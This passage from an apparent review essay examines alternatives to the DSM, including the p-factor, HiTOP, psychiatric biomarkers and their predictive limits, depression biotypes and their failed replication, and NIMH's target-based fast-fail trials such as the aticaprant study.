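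The models differ in how they explain a symptom such as constant worry. In a correlated-factors model, worry reflects the internalizing factor, which correlates with the other factors. A higher-order model adds p above the factors, so p affects worry only through internalizing. In a bifactor model, worry directly reflects both p and an internalizing factor that is independent of p. "Internalizing" therefore has a narrower meaning in the bifactor model, covering only what internalizing symptoms share beyond p, the general tendency to have symptoms of any kind.

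With three factors, the first two models fit equally well. If the correlations between the factors are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, a higher-order model with loadings on p of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduces them exactly, because each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). The bifactor model can in principle be distinguished from both. But in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?*, van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017) cite simulations in which the usual measures of fit favoured the bifactor model even though the researchers had generated the data from a higher-order model.

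The choice of model may matter less for p than for the specific factors that remain after p is removed. Caspi and colleagues compared eight models in the Environmental Risk study, which has followed 2,232 British twins since childhood. People's p scores correlated between 0.69 and 0.99 across models and were about 50% heritable in all of them. But the specific factors were mostly unreliable, and the researchers warn against giving them much meaning.

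### Is p a cause?

Caspi and Moffitt (2018), in *All for One and One for All*, argue that one dimension, p, can measure a person's liability to mental disorder and the disorder's severity and persistence, with thought disorder at the extreme. The Dunedin team's 2014 paper had concluded that researchers should assume by default that any biomarker, cause or treatment relates first to p and not to the particular disorder they are studying. If so, a brain measure that distinguishes depressed patients from healthy people may only be detecting mental illness in general, not depression.

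*The general factor of psychopathology* (2020) takes a more modest view of p, arguing that it is most plausibly an index of impairment, or how badly someone is doing. Such an index might help a clinician decide how long or intensive a treatment should be. The twin data fit this reading fairly well. Childhood maltreatment, low IQ and a family history of mental illness all predicted p, but p added practically nothing once Caspi and colleagues had included the scores for internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder.

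Others doubt that there is anything to explain beyond the correlations. Van Bork and colleagues point out that factor analysis will always produce a general factor at some level when all the symptoms in a survey correlate positively, so finding one is not evidence of a common cause. Its heritability is not evidence of one either, because p will be heritable if whatever makes the symptoms correlate is heritable. Watts, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of the P-Factor Literature*, add that researchers have mistaken good statistical fit for validity and that the general factors they extract replicate poorly.

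A small example shows why correlations can't settle the matter. Suppose a survey gives this result:

| | Insomnia | Fatigue | Poor concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fatigue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poor concentration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

One explanation is that the symptoms share a common cause. If that cause correlates at 0.71 with each symptom and the symptoms have no other connection, any two of them will correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

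The other explanation has no common cause at all. Insomnia makes people tired, tired people can't concentrate, and people who have fallen behind at work lie awake. Suppose each symptom equals 0.2 times each of the other two plus an independent disturbance of its own, with a variance of 0.72:

insomnia = 0.2 × fatigue + 0.2 × poor concentration + own disturbance

The other two symptoms have matching equations. Solving the three together gives each symptom as 1.11 times its own disturbance plus 0.28 times each of the other two. Its variance is 0.72 × (1.11² + 2 × 0.28²), or 1, and its covariance with another symptom is 0.72 × (2 × 1.11 × 0.28 + 0.28²), or 0.5 (from unrounded figures), so the table is exactly the same.

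An experiment could distinguish the two models. Suppose a sleeping pill lowers insomnia by one point and keeps it there. Fatigue should not change under the common-cause model, but should fall by 0.25 points under the second. Network theory, which treats disorders as sets of symptoms that cause one another, starts from the second model. Real disorders could easily involve both. A common cause could also lie outside the brain, since poverty or violence at home could produce many kinds of symptoms at once.

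### HiTOP, a classification without biology

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of psychologists and psychiatrists published in 2017, turns this kind of research into a classification. Like RDoC, it replaces categories with dimensions, but it derives them from symptoms alone. Individual symptoms and personality traits are at the bottom. Those that tend to occur together form syndromes, and related syndromes form groups such as fear and distress. Broad spectra such as internalizing and thought disorder are above these groups, and a general factor may be at the top. A patient who now receives separate diagnoses of depression, generalized anxiety and PTSD would get a high distress score and more detailed scores showing which symptoms are worst.

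HiTOP's advantage comes partly from using scores, which keep information about severity that yes-or-no diagnoses lose. Suppose a symptom's severity and disability a year later both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30. If clinicians diagnose the most severe 10% of people, the diagnosis correlates with later disability at only about 0.18, because it treats someone just over the line the same as someone far beyond it. Scores can also be more reliable than diagnoses, as patients' ratings of their own depression were in the DSM-5 field trials.

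The genetic results give HiTOP some independent support. Grotzinger and colleagues' internalizing factor groups depression, anxiety and PTSD together, as HiTOP does. HiTOP places mania more tentatively, linking it to both internalizing and thought disorder. The genetic evidence puts bipolar disorder closer to schizophrenia.

However, much of the evidence for HiTOP, including the early Dunedin work, came from analyses of DSM diagnoses, so HiTOP is not fully independent of the manual. Researchers also disagree about its upper levels. In *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology*, Waldman (2023) considers the underlying structure unresolved despite extensive research. The spectra may also have similar causes. In the British twins, low childhood IQ, poverty and maltreatment were about equally related to internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder,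 although poor self-control in childhood was more strongly related to externalizing.

Like RDoC, HiTOP has difficulty with thresholds. But it is a serious rival to RDoC because clinicians could use its questionnaires now to measure dimensions that cross diagnostic lines. RDoC's more expensive measures have to improve on those questionnaires as well as on the DSM.

### From shared genes to circuits

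Genetic studies have so far identified broad processes and kinds of cell, but not circuits. The locus that Lee and Anttila linked to all eight disorders lies in DCC, a gene that helps guide growing nerve fibres in the developing brain. The risk that all 14 disorders share in Grotzinger and colleagues' study points to general processes such as the control of gene activity. Their schizophrenia and bipolar factor was more specific, concentrated in genes active in excitatory neurons, while the internalizing factor was associated with oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres. Both kinds of cell occur throughout the brain. These results might be useful to a drug company, but a psychiatrist can't use them to decide which circuit to examine in a patient.

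Disorders that share more genetic risk tend to look somewhat more alike in brain scans. *Structural brain imaging studies offer clues about the effects of the shared genetic etiology among neuropsychiatric disorders* found a correlation of 0.44 between genetic similarity and brain similarity across pairs of disorders. This correlation was barely significant, and it dropped to 0.35 without the pair of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The study also compared brain structure between diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about how circuits work.

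When NIMH emptied the genes column of the RDoC matrix, it wanted whole-genome evidence. A great deal of that evidence now exists, but most of it concerns diagnoses. To fill the genes cell for reward learning, geneticists would need a genome-wide association study of reward learning itself, and they would have to give tens of thousands of people a task that reliably ranks them by this ability.

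## Prediction studies: tests meant to diagnose patients or choose their treatment

A doctor can use a biomarker without knowing which genes or circuits underlie it, as long as it predicts something the doctor needs to know. RDoC's founders chose this kind of prediction as the test of their framework. Psychiatrists have looked for such biomarkers for about fifty years. *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (Abi-Dargham, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the most promising ones and concluded that the overwhelming majority had not proved reliable, valid and useful enough for clinics to adopt.

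### From discovery to the clinic

Abi-Dargham and colleagues describe four stages that a biomarker has to pass. First, researchers choose a clinical decision that the test could improve, ideally a high-stakes one such as whether to prescribe clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can change a patient's life but has serious side effects. Second, they have to show that the measure reflects the illness rather than something that comes with it, such as medication or a tendency to move in the scanner. Most candidates fail at this stage. Third, researchers test the predictive model on people whose data were not used to build it. Finally, the test has to improve on the decisions doctors already make, at a price a clinic can afford.

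At the third stage, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A work group of the American Psychiatric Association suggested 0.8 as the minimum for a useful test.

Even a test that clears this bar can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people tested:

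chance that a positive is correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 1,000 people and a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, this gives:

| Prevalence | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

Researchers usually recruit similar numbers of patients and healthy volunteers, so their results resemble the first row. A family doctor is closer to the second, and a school screening programme may be closer to the third. (If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of only about 72%, so the minimum useful test would do worse than this one in every row.)

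A company already sells a blood test for autism, NeuroPointDx, which looks for patterns of metabolism in young children. In an industry-funded study, it identified autism with a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 91%. About 2% of school-aged children have an autism diagnosis. If doctors used the test to screen children at that prevalence, only about 11% of positive results would be correct. Abi-Dargham and colleagues found no evidence that the test improves screening, diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

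### The dexamethasone suppression test

The best-known laboratory test for depression long predates RDoC. The patient takes a small dose of dexamethasone, a synthetic steroid, late in the evening. In most people the drug suppresses the stress hormone cortisol until the end of the next day, but in many severely depressed people cortisol rises again within hours. In 1981 the psychiatrist Bernard Carroll and his colleagues reported that the test detected melancholia, a severe form of depression, with a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 96%, and many hospitals began to use it.

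Other researchers later found lower specificity. They saw abnormal results in people with dementia or anorexia, in people withdrawing from alcohol, and in people who had recently lost weight, all of whom a psychiatrist needs the test to distinguish from people with depression. If 10% of the patients on a ward have melancholia, Carroll's figures mean that 65% of positive results are correct, but this falls to 27% if the specificity is really 80%. By the end of the 1980s psychiatrists had largely stopped using the test for diagnosis.

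Sensitivity was also lower, often below 50%, when researchers compared the test with the DSM's major depression. Because that category is much broader than melancholia, it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the test itself. Later research suggested that an abnormal result before treatment was a poor predictor of who would improve, but that patients whose results were still abnormal after treatment were more likely to relapse. The test may therefore have provided some information about the course of the illness, even though it was poor at diagnosing it.

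### What a diagnosis can't be used to prove

Suppose that 60% of patients with major depression have disease A, the rest have disease B, and a blood test detects A perfectly. Judged against the DSM diagnosis, the test has a sensitivity of only 60%. Adjusting it to match the diagnosis more closely would make it flag people with B as well, so it would become worse at distinguishing A from B.

A test trained to reproduce a DSM label can't show that the label is wrong, because every disagreement with the label counts as an error by the test. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* calls this reference-standard problem a "Catch-22" for anyone who hopes to replace the DSM with a brain-based classification.

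Researchers can use response to treatment to test a diagnosis without assuming that its boundaries are in the right place. They could randomly assign everyone with the diagnosis to a drug or a placebo. If the drug helped people with A but not people with B, the diagnosis would be combining patients who need different treatment. The course of the illness can serve the same purpose, for example if people with A relapse twice as often. Neither outcome is fully independent of symptoms, since most trials measure improvement on a symptom scale.

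Kendler similarly argues in *DSM Issues* that a new system might differ radically from the DSM, but that its supporters need to show it works better before they ask psychiatry to switch.

Most researchers still try to predict the diagnosis, which is easier than predicting treatment response. *Machine learning for immune biomarkers in severe mental illness*, a review of 43 studies with 11,556 participants, found that most tried to diagnose patients and few tried to predict treatment response. The AUCs for diagnosis ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. The studies averaged fewer than 270 participants, so the highest values probably reflect small samples more than differences in the immune system.

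### Recognising depression from a brain scan

*A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (Winter, Blanke and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most thorough attempts to diagnose depression from brain scans. The researchers studied 856 people with current or past major depression and 945 healthy people. They measured brain structure, wiring, and activity at rest and during a task, and calculated a polygenic score for depression. They then trained and tested 4 million models.

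Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for a model that guesses. The models scored between 48.1% and 62.0%, and combining the different kinds of scan didn't help. In a preprint of the study, Winter and colleagues also report 70.5% for a questionnaire on childhood maltreatment and 70.6% for one on current social support. Both questionnaires cost almost nothing and were more accurate than any of the scans, though depressed people may remember their childhood or judge their friendships more bleakly, which would inflate the questionnaires' accuracy.

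To test whether unreliable diagnoses could explain the poor result, Winter and colleagues estimated the models' scores after correcting for a diagnostic reliability of 0.28, the kappa from the DSM-5 field trials. The best model based on a single kind of scan rose from 61.5% to 71.8%, and a combination of models rose to 73.4%. This correction is probably too generous, because the clinicians in Winter's study used structured interviews, which tend to produce better agreement than the ordinary interviews in the field trials.

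A better objection is that many of the patients were not very ill. Some had recovered by the time of the scan, and the models made fewer mistakes with people who had more severe symptoms. But restricting the analysis to people who were currently depressed, or to those with repeated episodes, did not produce noticeably better models.

These results make it very unlikely that a standard scan will work as a general test for major depression. They don't rule out that some of the patients have a distinct biology, so many researchers now look for subtypes instead.

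### The four subtypes of depression

In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes of depression, or "biotypes", based on brain connectivity. The result attracted attention because the subtypes also differed in their response to transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a treatment that stimulates the brain with a magnetic coil held against the head. They seemed to be the kind of brain-based grouping that RDoC was created to find.

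*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019) describes the method Drysdale's team used. The team scanned 220 patients and measured roughly 35,000 connections between brain regions. They kept only the connections that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms, which left fewer than 180. Next they used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. This produced two scales, one related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety and insomnia. Finally, they scored the patients on both scales and used an algorithm to group those with similar scores.

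Dinga and colleagues followed the same steps with 187 Dutch patients and at first found two similarly high correlations between brain and symptoms, 0.99 and 0.97. But when they built the scales on nine tenths of the patients and tested them on the rest, the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the collapse. The Dutch analysis used 150 connections for 187 people. If each person were assigned a random number, the best-weighted combination of 150 unrelated brain measures would account for about 150/186, or 81%, of the variation in those numbers, which is a correlation of about 0.90. The real procedure also chose the best weights for the symptoms, and it started with connections that already correlated with them, so a result close to 1 was almost guaranteed. When Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms so that each patient's scan was paired with someone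 else's answers, they often got correlations just as high.

The subtypes had a similar weakness. A clustering algorithm divides people into groups whether or not any groups exist. Dinga and colleagues generated artificial patients from a continuous distribution with no groups in it, and the algorithm often separated them as neatly as it had separated the real patients. Leaving out one of the 187 patients could also change which connections and symptoms mattered and which patients were grouped together.

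The Dutch study did not exactly repeat Drysdale's, as Dinga and colleagues acknowledge. Drysdale's patients were in an active episode that had resisted treatment. The Dutch group included people with only an anxiety disorder, and 30% of the whole group scored below the usual cutoff for depression on the day of the scan. The Dutch study also did not test the prediction about TMS. And overfitting can't easily explain one of Drysdale's results. When the team sorted 92 further patients by their scans alone, each group had symptoms similar to those of the original subtype. The replication therefore shows that Drysdale's statistics were too weak to establish four subtypes, but not that there are none.

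Grosenick and Liston (2026), in *Multimodal Representation Learning for Parsing Biological Heterogeneity in Psychiatric Neuroimaging*, present the original group's side. They accept that the method overfits in small samples and have since added safeguards against it. In a later, larger sample, they found three scales instead of two, because anxiety and insomnia fell on separate scales. The correlation between brain and symptoms in held-out patients was about 0.62 at a single site. Similar methods gave correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 in broad samples from many sites.

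Grosenick and Liston attribute the difference mainly to the mixture of patients, since they consistently find weaker links in samples with many mild cases. This is plausible and would help explain the Dutch result. It would also limit the test's usefulness, because most depressed people a doctor sees are less ill than those studied at one research hospital. A randomised trial at several sites is now testing whether the subtypes can improve treatment, and its result should count for more than any further analysis of correlations.

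### Models that failed in the next trial

Most researchers test a model on patients held back from their own sample. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, showed how misleading this can be. They used data from 1,513 patients in five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, which had similar designs and measured symptoms on the same scale. The models used 217 pieces of information about each patient at the start, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict who would be in remission four weeks later.

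| How they tested the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build it | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

A researcher with only one trial would have stopped at the second row and might have published that result as a modest success. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may have missed important information (they recorded nothing about social circumstances, for example), or that outcomes may depend on how each trial was run. The first explanation seems insufficient on its own, because the models predicted poorly even when tested across the most similar trials.

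Other researchers have since had more success with schizophrenia. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that a model built on 384 patients generalised when it used 33 informative predictors. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, the model failed to generalise even with 1,414 patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models built on patients with established schizophrenia and tested on patients in a first episode of psychosis, or the reverse. These models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%, and still worked with only eight or nine variables.

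Chekroud's result doesn't rule out prediction across trials, but the more successful models relied on clinical and social information that a psychiatrist can collect by asking. The finding about uninformative predictors is also a problem for models built on thousands of brain measures.

### Predicting the response to antidepressants

Depressed patients often try several drugs before one helps, so a test that picked the right drug at the start would be useful. Two large trials looked for such a test. The International Study to Predict Optimized Treatment in Depression (iSPOT-D) randomly assigned patients to escitalopram, sertraline or venlafaxine. The American trial EMBARC assigned about 300 patients to sertraline or placebo.

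EMBARC's placebo group let researchers tell predictive markers from prognostic ones. In 2020 a team that included the psychiatrist Amit Etkin used EMBARC data to build a model from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The model predicted improvement on sertraline but not on placebo, and it worked across different sites and recording equipment. EEG is also much cheaper than a brain scan. No one has yet shown that patients do better when a doctor uses the model to choose their drug.

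iSPOT-D supplied some of the data for the most developed set of circuit subtypes, which comes from the laboratory of Leanne Williams at Stanford. Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, scanned 801 patients at rest and during tasks. Instead of searching tens of thousands of connections, they calculated 41 measures from six circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety. They expressed each measure as a distance from the healthy average, which a doctor could read much like a blood test. An algorithm then sorted the patients into six groups without using any information about symptoms or treatment.

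Tozzi and colleagues also applied the tests that Dinga's team had proposed. The six groups were more distinct than groups drawn from continuous data (p = 0.016), whereas groups based only on resting scans were not. This is progress over the 2017 study, but the groups still overlapped heavily. They scored 0.065 on an index where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means that people are about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own.

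The evidence on treatment comes from the 250 patients whom the researchers reassessed afterwards. Three differences stood out:

- Patients with unusually strong connections within three circuits at rest did better than other patients on a behavioural therapy (p = 0.037).
- Patients with weak connections in the attention circuit did worse on that therapy (p = 0.002).
- Patients with an overactive cognitive control circuit, which helps people to hold back a response, did better on venlafaxine (p = 0.034). Of these patients, 64% responded.

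Only 46 people had the behavioural therapy and 50 had venlafaxine, so each comparison involved few patients. Six groups and five treatments also allow up to 30 comparisons (the researchers skipped the smallest), and chance alone would produce one or two "significant" results out of 30. Only the second finding comes close to remaining significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

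Another problem with using these results to choose a treatment is that each one compares a group with other patients on the same treatment, while a doctor needs to know which of two treatments would be better for the same patient. Tozzi and colleagues say new studies should assign patients to treatment by subtype, which would answer that question directly.

### The cognitive biotype

Williams and others have also proposed a "cognitive biotype" of depression, in which the circuit for cognitive control is underactive. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) summarises the case for it in the planning papers for the next DSM. According to those papers, about 25% of depressed patients have this biotype, and these patients respond poorly to the usual antidepressants but benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy or TMS.

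The 801 patients in Tozzi's study don't fit this picture well. The researchers had predicted a group with an underactive control circuit, but the one their algorithm found contained only 15 people, or about 2%. A much larger group of 258 had an *overactive* control circuit and made more errors on several tests of attention and control. Defining the biotype by a cutoff on one circuit could include one depressed patient in four, while Tozzi's algorithm, which compared patients on all 41 measures at once, included about one in fifty. These figures are not strictly comparable because the methods differ, but anyone who wants to use the biotype in a clinic will have to choose a definition.

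### Psychosis, inflammation and EEG

The most ambitious alternative to the DSM's psychotic disorders comes from the Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), an American consortium. It gave people with psychosis cognitive tests, EEG recordings, eye-tracking tasks and brain scans, and found three biotypes that cut across diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. According to Psychiatry at the Margins, one finding is that patients with low "intrinsic EEG activity" may respond better to clozapine. This has not yet been validated, but if a trial confirmed it, it would meet the review's standard of helping with a high-stakes decision.

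Polygenic scores for schizophrenia are further from use. People with scores in the top 10% have 2.3 times other people's odds of a diagnosis. If about 1% of other people develop schizophrenia, roughly 2.3% of the high scorers do. The DSM planners concede that the scores may add little to asking about family history.

Almost any hospital laboratory can measure C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver makes more of during inflammation. About 27% of depressed patients have raised levels. The DSM planning papers cite evidence that these patients do better on certain other antidepressants than on selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most commonly prescribed kind. Infection, obesity and many physical illnesses also raise CRP, so a high level doesn't show that inflammation is causing the depression, but the test could still be useful if it predicts which drug will work.

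Two trials of infliximab, an anti-inflammatory drug, show why such a prediction needs a second test. In the first, reported in 2013, the drug did no better than placebo overall in 60 patients with treatment-resistant depression, but it seemed to help those with high levels of CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, and to do worse than placebo in the others. A later trial in bipolar depression enrolled only patients with signs of inflammation, and the drug again did no better than placebo. The trials differed in their patients and in how they defined inflammation, so the second doesn't rule out a benefit for patients with ordinary depression and high inflammation. *Advancing precision psychiatry and targeted treatments* recommends that future trials of anti-inflammatory drugs select their patients by biomarker.

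Abi-Dargham and colleagues include two EEG signals on their short list of candidates that they think deserve definitive tests. One is the N170, a voltage change about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a face, which might identify a subgroup of autistic people. The other is the error-related negativity, which appears just after a person makes a mistake and might predict who will develop generalised anxiety disorder. Because the error-related negativity would forecast a future illness, researchers could test it without relying on a diagnosis when they record it, but they would still need one later to count who had become ill.

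Doctors already have one useful biological test in autism, a genetic test that identifies particular syndromes within the diagnosis but does not diagnose autism itself. Rare variants linked to autism turn up in about 15% of autistic people, with no single variant in more than 1%, and some also indicate a risk of other medical problems. Researchers have known since 1961 that many autistic people have high serotonin in their blood, and the share with high levels has stayed above 25% even as the diagnosis has become far more common. But nobody has run a prospective study of whether high blood serotonin predicts autism in infants or the response to drugs that act on serotonin.

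### Drug trials that choose patients by biomarker

Drug companies have a strong reason to want these tests, because they could make trials much smaller. Suppose that 40% of depressed patients improve on placebo, and that a drug raises this to 70% in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. In a trial of all patients, the share who improved would be only 7.5 percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo, and the company would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a biomarker identified the quarter who benefit, a trial of only those patients would need about 40 in each group.

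Etkin founded Alto Neuroscience on this idea. The company tested its drug ALTO-100 in depressed patients selected for poor memory, which it took as a sign that the drug would help them. In October 2024 it announced that the drug had not beaten placebo in a trial of about 300 people. A failure like this is hard to interpret because the drug may not work, or the biomarker may not identify the patients it helps.

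Denovo Biopharma did better with liafensine, which had not outperformed standard antidepressants in earlier trials of unselected patients with treatment-resistant depression. Denovo searched the DNA of past participants, found a variant in the gene ANK3 that seemed to mark those who had benefited, and ran a new trial in carriers. In that trial, liafensine lowered depression scores by about four points more than placebo on a 60-point scale. This is the most encouraging result of its kind in depression, because Denovo fixed the biomarker in advance and tested it in new patients. A larger trial that also randomised people without the variant would show how much of the benefit depends on it. Denovo found the marker by searching the genome for a variant linked to response to one drug, without using RDoC's circuits or constructs.

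### The next DSM and other plans

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of its manual. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) lists "biomarkers and biological factors" as one of the four parts that would make up a future assessment. Bruce Cuthbert, who had led RDoC at NIMH, and Anissa Abi-Dargham, the first author of the 2023 review, headed the subcommittee on that part.

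Their paper, *The Future of DSM* (Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues, 2026), finds no biomarker specific and sensitive enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease (discussed in the section on historical reclassifications). The subcommittee's next job is to write criteria for listing candidate biomarkers.

Psychiatry at the Margins describes the planners' example of how the proposed structure of Cuthbert's new manual would work. A patient has prolonged grief, PTSD and alcohol use disorder, and a brain scan shows an overreactive amygdala. The clinician would record the scan finding in a separate part of the assessment from the three diagnoses, which would still be based on symptoms. The association eventually hopes for "biologically grounded diagnostic categories", which is close to what RDoC proposed in 2010.

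*The Precision Mental Health Commission* (2026), a comment published in June, announces an initiative to redefine mental disorders by how brain circuits function and to match treatment to the result. The comment compares this approach to advances in treating heart disease and cancer, much as Insel did.

*ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a September 2026 paper by a task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP), whose members come from universities, drug companies, NIMH and the US Food and Drug Administration. The task force argues that discovery is no longer the main bottleneck, because psychiatry has many promising signals but very few have been independently validated. It wants researchers to test candidates in existing datasets before paying for new trials, collect data the same way at every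 site, and share negative results.

Following these recommendations would have exposed several of the failures above much earlier. However, they apply only to drug development, and the task force treats routine clinical use as a separate, later step. Sahib Khalsa, the paper's first author, told Kuntz that a test matters to a clinician if knowing the result would lead to a better decision for the patient.

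## Clinical trials that had to show an effect on their target

Researchers can test whether changing a circuit relieves a symptom by running a clinical trial that measures both. NIMH began a programme of such trials in 2012, and in 2014 Insel set out a similar approach for the institute's trials in general. These trials also test RDoC's constructs, because if biology and behaviour belong in one construct, a treatment that changes the biology should change how people act and feel.

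### What NIMH asks for

Under a policy it calls experimental therapeutics, NIMH requires researchers who apply for trial funding to name a target, the process through which they expect the treatment to work. In its guidance for applicants, NIMH accepts a neural pathway, a mental operation, or something in the patient's relationships or circumstances. A trial counts as positive only if patients improve and the target also changes.

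New treatments usually start on a two-phase grant. In a funding call for psychological and social treatments, NIH, NIMH's parent agency, offers up to two years of support for showing that a treatment changes its target. It then makes a "go/no-go" decision, and pays for up to three more years only if the researchers have met milestones agreed at the start. In the second phase, they must replicate the change in the target and test whether the treatment helps people by changing it. Before a larger confirmatory trial, NIMH wants evidence that the treatment changes its target and some sign that patients benefit. The larger trial must then replicate the effect on the target.

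Attention training for anxiety shows how an unreliable measure could make a trial miss its milestone. The training is a computer exercise, and its target is the tendency of people's attention to go straight to threatening faces. Suppose the milestone is a significant difference between real and sham training, and the real training reduces this tendency by half a standard deviation. If the task used to measure the tendency were perfectly reliable, the researchers would need about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting the milestone. If the task had a reliability of 0.4, the measured difference would be about 0.32 standard deviations, and they would need about 157 per group. A team that planned for 63 per group could easily get a "no-go" for a treatment that works.

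### What a failed trial can teach

When a drug does no better than placebo in an ordinary trial, nobody knows whether it failed to reach the brain, reached it without affecting the circuit, or changed the circuit without helping the patient. NIMH wanted trials that could tell these failures apart. One of the NIH calls for two-phase grants asks for results of high scientific value, "whether positive or negative". There are four possible outcomes, where "improved" means more than on placebo:

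| Target changed? | Patients improved? | What researchers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The proposed mechanism is still plausible, though the treatment may also work in another way |
| Yes | No | Changing this target, by this much and in these patients, is not enough |
| No | Yes | The treatment works through something else, or the measure missed the change |
| No | No | The idea is still untested, because the dose may have been too low or the measure too crude |

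The policy is most useful when the target changes and the patients don't improve, because researchers can then drop the target instead of trying another drug that acts on it. It is less useful when the patients also improve, because random assignment shows that the treatment caused both changes, but not that one caused the other. For example, patients who feel better for some other reason may then respond more strongly to a reward in the scanner.

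NIMH's *Fast-Fail Trial Shows New Approach to Identifying Brain Targets for Clinical Treatments* quotes Joshua Gordon, who succeeded Insel as director, as saying that negative results allow researchers to eliminate a target. But an unchanged scan isn't enough to eliminate one, because the scan may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. Researchers can at least check the dose of some drugs with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to show how many of the brain's receptors a drug occupies.

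### The kappa-opioid trial

NIMH called its 2012 programme Fast-Fail. Drug companies were leaving psychiatry, partly because they kept running large trials that failed after small early ones had looked promising. NIMH hoped that early trials with a brain measure would rule out bad ideas sooner.

The first full test of the approach was FAST-MAS, which tried a drug now called aticaprant as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. Aticaprant blocks the kappa-opioid receptor. In animals, stimulating this receptor reduces dopamine release in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and blocking it increases that release. The researchers expected the drug to make this region respond more strongly to rewards, and hoped that patients would then enjoy things more. A PET study had already shown that 10 mg a day occupies nearly all of the brain's kappa receptors at peak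 occupancy.

The trial enrolled 89 adults at six American sites. All had anhedonia and a mood or anxiety disorder, but about a fifth did not have major depression. For eight weeks, 45 took aticaprant and 44 took placebo. Before and after treatment, they did a task in a brain scanner in which a shape signaled whether a quick button press could win money, prevent a loss or make no difference. The main outcome was how much more active the ventral striatum was when participants anticipated a possible win than when nothing was at stake.

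The effect size in the table is the difference between the groups' averages at the end of treatment, measured in standard deviations. The averages are adjusted for where each group started.

| Measure | Aticaprant | Placebo | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum, expecting a possible win (main outcome) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Ventral striatum, expecting a possible loss | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.12 |
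| Snaith–Hamilton Pleasure Scale (lower is better) | 30.8 | 32.4 | 0.44 |
| Probabilistic Reward Task, growth in bias during the task (planned analysis) | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.10, favouring placebo |
| Probabilistic Reward Task, average bias | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.49 |
| Hamilton depression scale (lower is better) | 10.8 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| Hamilton anxiety scale (lower is better) | 11.0 | 10.6 | 0.09, favouring placebo |

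Andrew Krystal, who led the trial, told NIMH that it had established "proof of mechanism". Morris and colleagues later cited the trial as an example of what RDoC had made possible. They also cited a study in which magnetic stimulation of a movement area of the brain reduced slowness in people with schizophrenia or depression.

The main result was statistically sound, but most of the difference came from the placebo group. Activity rose from 0.63 to 0.72 on aticaprant and fell from 0.64 to 0.33 on placebo. The researchers noted that people often respond less when they repeat this task. If so, the drug mostly prevented a decline, which is still an effect on the brain but not quite the one they had predicted. The larger effect for losses was also hard to explain with a theory about pleasure. The researchers suggested that the ventral striatum may respond to anything that matters to a person,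 good or bad.

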